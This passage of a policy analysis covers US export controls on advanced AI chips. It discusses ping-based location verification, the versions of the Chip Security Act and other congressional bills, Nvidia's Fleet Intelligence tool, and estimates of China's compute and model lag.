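Avellar and Grunewald compare pings with older ways of checking where chips are. The effectiveness ratings in this table are their judgements, since nobody yet uses pings or random recalls to enforce export controls.

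| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping | Servers time the chip's signed reply | Works only when the chip is online | High |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors compare serial numbers with records | Expensive, and the owner can stage the scene | High |
| Live video | Cameras show the racks to a remote auditor | AI can generate a false picture | Medium |
| Random recall | The owner must quickly send chosen chips to a US embassy or office | Needs trained staff and secure storage | High |
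| Export documents | Auditors trace invoices and shipping records | Forgery and hidden ownership | Low |

The case against the Super Micro co-founder and two other men shows how an inspection can fail. According to the indictment, the defendants had already sent the real servers to China and put non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers in their place. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. An inspector who only read the labels would have found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works, and suggest that a powered-on chip could prove its identity with its key.

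Random recalls would be harder to fake. Under their proposal, BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American office. The sample could be small. If an owner had diverted 10% of its chips, a recall of 30 would include at least one missing chip with a probability of

1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 96%.

Removing 30 chips from a large data centre would cause little disruption. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre found that the operators already replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults.

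Asking owners to declare where their chips are is the cheapest option, but some owners are more reliable than others. Microsoft has a reputation and American assets to lose if it lies about its chips in Malaysia, whereas a front company set up to smuggle chips will sign a false declaration.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using pings for continuous monitoring, video for periodic checks, and visits where the risk is high or something looks wrong. This would suit BIS because it has few officers abroad. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, nearly double its 2026 budget. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough and propose that BIS accredit private auditors.

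Pings would be cheap by comparison. The chip software would cost an estimated $1 million or less to develop, and a server network would cost an estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about the price of 400 H200s at $30,000 each.

### The Chip Security Act

BIS does not currently require exporters to fit chips with location verification. The Chip Security Act would change this, though how much depends on the version of the bill.

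The original *Chip Security Act*, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Licence holders would have had to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user, or had been the target of tampering. The bill covered AI chips and computers already under export controls.

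The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post, compares its deadlines with those of the original and finds that several doubled. The committee's version also lets Commerce choose among different kinds of check. These could include on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The office estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

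In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a further revision as an amendment to the NDAA, the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) names three acceptable mechanisms and lets Commerce approve others:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site.
- Periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for. These must come from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable. An American company must also certify that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
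- Ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server.

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Commerce may require them |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
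| Adoption of those Commerce judges appropriate | Required within two more years | Optional, within two more years | Optional, within two more years |

Under the June version, Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on which mechanisms were effective and affordable, and 270 days to propose regulations. The requirement would apply only to the extent that it matched the department's own recommendations, so an administration that disliked tracking could comply by recommending light measures and adopting them. After giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification, Commerce could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

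If Congress enacted this version in December 2026, exporters might not have to use any mechanism until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not follow until late 2030. Commerce could move faster than these upper limits.

Rehman also objects to the word "periodic". If an owner knows when auditors are coming, it can move chips back or set up replicas in time, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. This is a good objection. The bill would allow surprise visits but not require them.

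The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that supports the bill, points out that audits would suit data centres that stay offline for security, where a chip can't answer a ping. But because the House made pings optional, Commerce could satisfy the law without them.

### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

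Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a rudimentary version of ping-based verification for the H100, and they think regulators could introduce the method in about a year. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to two people with direct knowledge cited by Reuters. This shows that tracking works on a large scale when the owner cooperates, but it is weaker evidence that tracking would work against a smuggler who controls the chip and wants to mislead the server.

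Trade associations have also argued that companies should validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it. The Center for AI Safety calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system worldwide without deploying it. Commerce could avoid this problem by starting in a few countries where diversion is common. The June text would allow this, since it lets the department vary the mechanisms by region and company.

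Nvidia may have been more confident in private than its trade group was in public. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had reacted to proposed technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also quotes him saying that the representatives "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions.

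Foster's account is plausible, but the only evidence for it is his own statement. It also doesn't specify which safeguards Nvidia had in mind, which matters because timing replies from honest customers is much easier than resisting someone who has taken a chip apart. Regardless, the association's description of the 2026 versions as "infeasible" is hard to defend, because an exporter could comply through inspections, which are expensive but not new.

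### Security, trust and Beijing's suspicions

Any new software on a chip gives hackers something else to attack. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft bill it examined did not specify what would happen if an attacker broke into the protected part of a chip or a user falsified its signals. The June version would require Commerce to study such attacks and estimate their cost. It also makes clear that Commerce need not impose any mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. These provisions help, but a regulator would still have to judge whether a particular design was safe.

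CSIS also warned that poorly designed tracking could damage foreign customers' trust in American chips. All three versions would let Commerce keep a record of every AI chip in a foreign country, which that country's government might reasonably dislike. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, replies that verification would let the United States export more chips with confidence. The same argument appears in the May 2025 bill, and the June text would have Commerce recommend looser controls for countries whose chips carry the mechanisms. A buyer in Malaysia might accept tracking in return for easier licences, but would have little reason to welcome it if Commerce didn't loosen anything.

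The Chinese government suspects that the United States could use its chips to spy on their owners or switch them off. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 and asked about "backdoor safety risks", meaning hidden ways into the chips. According to the newsletter article *Beijing's Nvidia Refusal*, Chinese state media described compromised hardware bringing down power grids and transport networks. Nvidia says its tracking software can only read information and has no "kill switch" for disabling a chip remotely.

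Some American proposals gave Beijing grounds for concern. The Senate bill, introduced less than three months before the summons, would have directed Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for the ping method from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, listed remotely locking down chips in restricted locations as a possible later step.

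Huizenga's June text moves away from this, stating that the law does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area) or any change to the hardware. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, described similar protection for chips' functionality in the March version. But Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and could not connect until someone had verified it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Chinese officials could reasonably see location checks as a first step towards remote control, even though a ping by itself can't disable a chip.

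### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

While Congress debated the bill, Nvidia built its own location tool. It announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as optional software for monitoring chip performance across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia presented the tool as a way to combat smuggling, and said that it lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It uses server data and communication delays to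 check whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

The requirement undermines the claim that location checks are infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate. Nvidia can also enforce the requirement by refusing to supply customers that won't install the software. Nvidia had reportedly begun to apply similar pressure in Southeast Asia, where cloud companies had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

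But the requirement covers only part of the market. Fleet Intelligence was running on just over 100,000 data-centre chips when Nvidia made the announcement, whereas Humain alone plans to buy 600,000. The rule applies to cloud companies, but in several smuggling cases the buyer claimed to want the servers for its own use, and such a front company might not count as a neocloud. For customers the rule doesn't cover, Nvidia still relies on visits after delivery, the same kind of check that the Super Micro defendants allegedly used replicas to pass.

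## What has Congress tried to put into law?

Most chip controls are BIS regulations, which an administration can loosen without a vote in Congress, as it did for the H200 in January 2026. Since 2025, members of both parties have tried to write parts of the controls into law, so that only another law could remove them. One of their five main bills, the Chip Security Act, would make exporters keep track of their chips. The other four would change who may buy or rent advanced chips and who may buy the machines that make them.

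None of the five had become law by 8 December 2026. That day, House Republicans published a new text of the annual defence bill, which would ban selling China the most advanced chips.

### American buyers first

Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Elizabeth Warren (D-Massachusetts) promoted the GAIN AI Act in 2025. It would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern". An American start-up waiting for H200s, for example, would have been served before Tencent. The bill set no limit on what China could buy once American demand was met, but it could have worked almost like a ban while chips were scarce.

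Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to supply foreign ones, so the bill would solve a problem that did not exist. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy large numbers of chips for their own data centres, supported the bill.

The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the defence bill, the NDAA, which it passed 77 to 20 in October 2025. House and Senate leaders then negotiated a final text in private. They dropped the act after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). On 3 December 2025, Jensen Huang met Trump and Republican senators in Washington. He told reporters that leaving the act out was wise and that the act would have hurt the United States more than the AI diffusion rule. Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

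Banks has since said that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The White House probably had more influence than Nvidia's lobbying, because Republicans controlled both chambers and needed a defence bill that Trump would sign. But no recorded vote shows who removed the provision, or why.

A weaker form of the idea survives in the January 2026 BIS rule, which requires exporters to certify that their sales to China won't delay American orders, though BIS can drop that requirement at any time.

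### Treating chips like arms sales

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act in response to the H200 decision. The version his committee approved in January 2026 divides advanced chips into two classes.

The lower class includes the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Before approving a licence to sell these chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or certain other countries, the Commerce Department would have to give two congressional committees 30 days' notice, or 60 during the summer recess. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale.

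Commerce would have to refuse every application to sell chips in the upper class, which includes Nvidia's main Blackwell chips, and nobody could waive the ban. Commerce would also have to refuse applications for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reached the speed or density thresholds of the lower class. Mast wanted to prevent another H20, which Nvidia designed to fall just under BIS's limits. Nvidia could keep applying to sell the H200, but it could not offer China a new chip with the same performance.

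The 30-day review comes from the Arms Export Control Act, which has governed large weapons sales since 1976. Khawam notes that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions under that law to block arms sales, and that none has stopped a sale. The president can veto a resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A president determined to sell H200s could therefore almost certainly do so.

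Congress gets most of its influence over arms sales before the formal notice. The State Department confidentially shows planned sales to the committees, often 20 to 40 days before that notice, and generally waits if a chair or the senior member of the other party objects. The AI OVERWATCH Act could not guarantee that Commerce would adopt this custom.

The notices would still matter, because Congress currently learns about chip sales late. The public found out about the H200 approvals only in November 2026, months after BIS granted them. Under the bill, members would have heard about each application while they could still object to it.

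The January version would also have cancelled existing licences for both classes of chip in the countries of concern. Commerce could not have issued new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for keeping the American lead in AI. The performance thresholds would have stayed fixed for at least 24 months after that. Khawam calculated that this would cover most of Trump's second term.

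The bill would also loosen some controls. American cloud companies that met security and ownership standards could send chips to their own data centres in most countries without certain licences. This exemption resembles the diffusion rule's scheme for trusted operators and gives companies such as Microsoft and Amazon a reason to support a bill that Nvidia opposes.

### The vote of January 2026

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill. He commented "Correct" when sharing a social media post that described it as an attack on the president's authority.

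The bill would reduce authority that Congress itself gave the president. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control exports under laws that delegate that job to them. Congress has taken back some of that power before. In the defence act for 1999, it moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's stricter control because members feared that technology was leaking to China.

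The satellite case also illustrates the risk that an export control set by statute will be slow to undo if it proves to be a mistake, whereas BIS could withdraw a mistaken rule in weeks. American satellite makers blamed the stricter treatment for lost foreign sales, but Congress did not let the president relax it until the defence act for 2013.

A few days before the committee met, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill over two days. Their posts shared phrases, and two contained the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the I in "AI". Several called the bill a Democratic project, although a Republican wrote it and most of its cosponsors are Republicans. The publication Model Republic found that some of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns. It did not establish who, if anyone, had paid for these posts. Mast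 blamed Huang and his "paid minions", but Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

On 21 January the committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting "present". Almost every Republican on the committee supported it, although a Trump adviser had publicly opposed it.

### Renting chips and making them

The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. Neither party had more than 220 seats, so at least 149 members of each voted for it.

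The bill would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access. BIS's rule of November 2026 already restricts remote access, but a statute would give the restriction a firmer legal basis, since BIS had long advised that its regulations did not cover renting such access. A statute could also cover Chinese customers of data centres inside the United States, whom the November rule appears to leave out.

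The MATCH Act is about the foreign machines China needs to make its own chips. The most important suppliers outside the United States include ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. ASML has never been allowed to sell China its most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, but it still sells older models there. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue.

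The bill would restrict new sales of machines to China and the servicing of those already there. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls with Washington's, under the threat that it would otherwise apply its own to their companies. American toolmakers would gain from this, since they lose business when foreign rivals can supply Chinese factories that they can't.

The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argued that allies should agree on export restrictions. The allies have some reason to complain, because Dutch and Japanese companies would bear most of the cost. But separate national controls can fail if even one country keeps selling to Chinese chipmakers.

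### How bipartisan is the support?

| Bill | Clearest vote on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Senate, October 2025, as part of the defence bill | 77–20 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Full House, January 2026 | 369–22 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | House Foreign Affairs Committee, January 2026 | 42–2, one present |
| Chip Security Act | House Foreign Affairs Committee, March 2026 | Unanimous |
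| MATCH Act | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026 | Approved with members of both parties |

The votes on standalone chip bills are the best evidence of Congress's views, and they show strong support for controls in both parties. Votes on a whole defence bill are weak evidence of members' views on chips, because members may be voting on a war, a pay rise or a shipyard in their district. In July 2026 the House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212, almost entirely along party lines. Democrats voted against it mainly because of the war with Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026).

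Members also find it easier to support a bill in committee than to fight the White House over the final text. The Senate approved the GAIN AI Act, but negotiators later dropped it.

Industry opposition is broad too. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Nvidia, argues that the chip measures could undermine American competitiveness and complicate export policy. A former congressional staff member told Reuters that Nvidia was considered the biggest opponent of both the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, according to *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (The Straits Times, 2026).

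### The Senate package of July 2026

Supporters returned to the defence bill in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. By mid-July, Senate leaders had agreed to include all three in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's managers negotiate and add together. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news article republished by Senator Jim Banks' office, called this a big win for "China hawks". Negotiators had already shortened the ban on Blackwell-class sales from two years to 18 months as a concession.

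The shorter, 18-month ban would give Trump more time to allow the sales before he leaves office. If it took effect in late December 2026, it would end in June 2028, leaving him about seven months. A two-year ban would have left him only a few weeks. In August 2025, he had already said he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened Blackwell chip.

Beijing denounced the July package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). The chip measures had support in both parties, but their immediate obstacle was the defence bill, which was stalled by two disputes unrelated to chips. On 14 July, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the bill, citing the Iran war and the cost. House Republicans then tied their own version to the SAVE America Act, which would require stricter voter identification and which Senate Republicans did not have the votes to pass.

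### Huang's resignation and return

Members of Congress have proposed several bills to tighten controls on advanced AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, which would make smuggling easier to detect. The GAIN AI Act would require chipmakers to give American buyers priority over buyers in China and other countries of concern. The Senate included a version of it in its annual defense bill in October 2025, but the final law left it out.

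Leaders of both parties demanded investigations. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, supported looking into Huang's influence on American AI and chip policy. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, asked whether Trump's relationship with Huang had kept officials from investigating sooner. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, noted that Huang had been one of the strongest opponents of export controls, and said the affair "shines a whole new light on that discussion".

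Nvidia stood to earn billions from China, which is reason enough for its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to oppose export controls, and he had argued against them publicly for years. He disputes that Alice Huang is a Chinese asset. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that he maintains Nvidia complied with the controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. The department is still investigating Megaspeed, so its position could change.

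Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. Its board cited input from the US government and said his return posed no national security risk, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). As the title suggests, Trump took credit for the decision.

The chip package had been in the Senate's amendment since July, but the scandal made it harder to oppose. On 9 November, Banks and Warren issued a joint statement calling on Congress to pass the AI OVERWATCH Act in the defence bill. Three days later Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, described "a developing consensus" on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). His support mattered because House leaders help decide what stays in the final defence bill. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit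 that favours the measures, said it would now be "costly for the White House to back Nvidia in a fight with Congress".

Lawmakers also criticised Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, for the administration's refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, and asked whether his department was supervising Nvidia's exports properly. Reuters reported that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push him out.

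### The agreement of 3 December

House committees interviewed Huang in private on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him on television two days later. Shortly before that hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, agreed to attach the three bills to the defence package. His committee handles export controls in the Senate, and he was the last lawmaker whose approval the supporters needed, according to Faisal.

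The agreement kept the main parts of the bills but changed some of their terms:

| Subject | Earlier proposal | Agreement of 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class sales to China | Two-year ban | Ban of at least 18 months |
| Other advanced chips | 30-day congressional review | 30-day congressional review |
| Chinese companies renting chips abroad | Remote Access Security Act | Provision in the AI OVERWATCH Act |
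| Servicing restricted machines in China | Ban | Allowed with US permission |
| Tracking exported chips | Location verification | Location tracking or inventory monitoring |

Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, backed the provision on renting. Warren supported all three bills. She wanted every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The agreement requires less, since an exporter could comply with it by monitoring its inventory.

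Huang also seems to have changed his position. At the hearing, Banks reminded him of Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment.

Nvidia would lose less by supporting the new measures than it might have lost by supporting the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. The company already can't sell Blackwell chips in China, and it had stopped shipping licensed H200s there in November. It had also just made its tracking software compulsory for many foreign cloud companies. But the ban would still remove Nvidia's chance to persuade Trump to allow Blackwell sales in China before mid-2028.

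The White House was in a weaker position to object than in 2025. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump might have to bargain. He could veto the whole defence bill over the chip provisions, but when he vetoed the defence bill for 2021, both chambers overrode him with more than the required two-thirds.

### The House text of 8 December

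Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, introduced the new text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its nine divisions cover intelligence, water projects and forest management as well as defense.

The Russian state news agency gave an account of the chip provisions in RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026). It reported two of them:

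- The Commerce Department would have to deny every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies in countries of concern, including China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea.
- For another group of chips, the total volume shipped to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States.

The first is the central measure of the AI OVERWATCH Act. The second closely matches the volume cap in BIS's January 2026 rule and was not among the terms reported on 3 December. Writing the cap into law would stop the administration from raising it by regulation. It would also implicitly give Congress's approval to H200 sales to China, which began as a decision by Trump and which many supporters of the bills wanted to end.

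The RIA Novosti account does not mention the 30-day review, the provision on renting, the Chip Security Act or the MATCH Act, so it leaves unclear which of them the House kept. It also does not say how long the ban would last. If the House dropped the review, Congress would have a firm rule for Blackwell chips and a cap for the H200, but no formal chance to object to a particular buyer such as Tencent.

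The MATCH Act's place was the least secure. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, said the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *Amerikaanse wet die ASML raakt mogelijk uitgesteld tot 2027* (2026), published on the morning of 8 December. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington to lobby against the bill, with meetings planned for 9 and 10 December.

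When the House text appeared, it still had to pass both chambers and reach Trump, and Congress wanted to finish by the end of the year. Any measure left out would expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it and win new committee votes in a Democratic-controlled Congress. Gallego expected there would still be enough support.

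## Have the controls held back Chinese AI?

China has far less compute than the United States, and American controls are a large part of the reason. Its best public models trail the best American ones by a few months, less than the difference in compute would suggest. It is harder to tell how much the controls contribute to that lag, because Chinese developers also have less money and can catch up in ways that need few chips.

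### Compute in China and the United States

*Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, draws on customs and production records to estimate that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI also counts chips by owner, and by that measure Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Their share had been falling.

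Epoch usually converts chips into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. Its median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. That total excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, puts at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026.

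China's main shortage seems to be of chips rather than data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in China, against 56 in the United States. That is about 43% of US capacity, but China has only about 14% as much AI compute. The comparison is rough, because the capacity figures cover data centres of every kind and published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

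Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its power capacity at 286 megawatts by counting the rooftop cooling units in satellite images and calculating how much heat they could remove. They then used Epoch's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside, and estimated that the campus has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

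Horinger is still large in absolute terms. At 40% of its advertised 16-bit speed, it could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 36 days, though Huawei's weaker software would probably make the run take longer.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as fast on average, so Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's equals 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and would reach only 6% at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty.

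Epoch got the figure of 1.5 million by working out how many chips Huawei could equip with memory. Fast AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM, freed up partly by smuggling in 2025 |
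| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these chips would use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024. According to The Decoder, Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between when the US announced HBM restrictions and when they took effect. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

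Epoch admits that the smuggling part of this model is speculative. It infers the quantity from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. But other analysts reach a similar result. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and still put Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

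Manufacturing is the other limit. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, doesn't have the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits only about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is about half the 224 million or so that TSMC fits with the process it will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Huawei plans to compensate by putting more silicon in each package, connecting thousands of chips together and, from 2030, stacking layers of circuitry in its AI chips. Epoch expects Nvidia to start stacking two years earlier, with denser circuitry.

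Some Chinese companies report better results. Iluvatar CoreX has published tests in which its Tiangai 300 chip beat the H200 on selected measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). Tests chosen by the manufacturer are weak evidence of general performance. Even a chip that matched the H200 would not by itself solve the memory shortage.

The main restrictions holding Huawei back are those on chipmaking machines and memory. Controls on Nvidia's exports stop Chinese buyers from making up the shortfall with imports.

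### How far behind are the models?

Most of the strongest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese, and the strongest closed models are American. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a useful but imperfect measure of the gap between Chinese and American AI.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a general index of AI ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

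In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's October 2026 finding for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar comparison with its own tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch's *Open-weight models* collects results for other abilities, and *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

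| What the test measured | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Cybersecurity, earlier in 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
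| Public benchmarks, after January 2025 | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks, after January 2025 | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Raschka's figure of three months and Epoch's of six to seven differ partly because they compared different models. Epoch published its cybersecurity result on 16 October, a week before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model ranked behind only one closed model on another general index at release.

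The lag also depends on when it is measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown by 29 days, only because no better open model had appeared. A lag in days is a poor measure of the difference in ability, which also depends on how fast the closed models are improving.

The comparisons also test different abilities. General indexes draw on well-known benchmarks, which every developer can train towards. The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that open models are weaker on unfamiliar problems than their public scores imply. The comparisons all leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so the true gap is probably larger.

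### Why isn't the model gap wider?

If a country's models depended only on its total compute, Chinese models would be much further behind. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, and the amount added worldwide grows about 2.5 times a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At that rate, sevenfold growth takes

ln 7 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 2.1 years.

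China would be roughly where the United States was two years ago. The measured lags are between three and ten months.

The calculation is crude because no developer trains one model on a whole country's chips. A company can build a strong model by giving one training run a large share of its compute, and then run short when it tries to serve customers or test new ideas. Moonshot seems to have had this problem. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. One reason for a developer short of compute to publish a model's weights is that other companies can then run the model on their own chips.

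More compute doesn't guarantee a better open model either. The best American open model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind the closed models. It was also almost three months behind Moonshot's Kimi, though Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot. The researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, called it "surprising" that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given their advantage in compute, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. He also thought that closed models tended to be more robust than open models with similar scores.

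Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain some of this. It lets a developer benefit from compute that a rival has used. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese companies of doing it on a large scale, and both tightened their defences in 2026. Moonshot replied that its own architectural changes produced K3's improvement.

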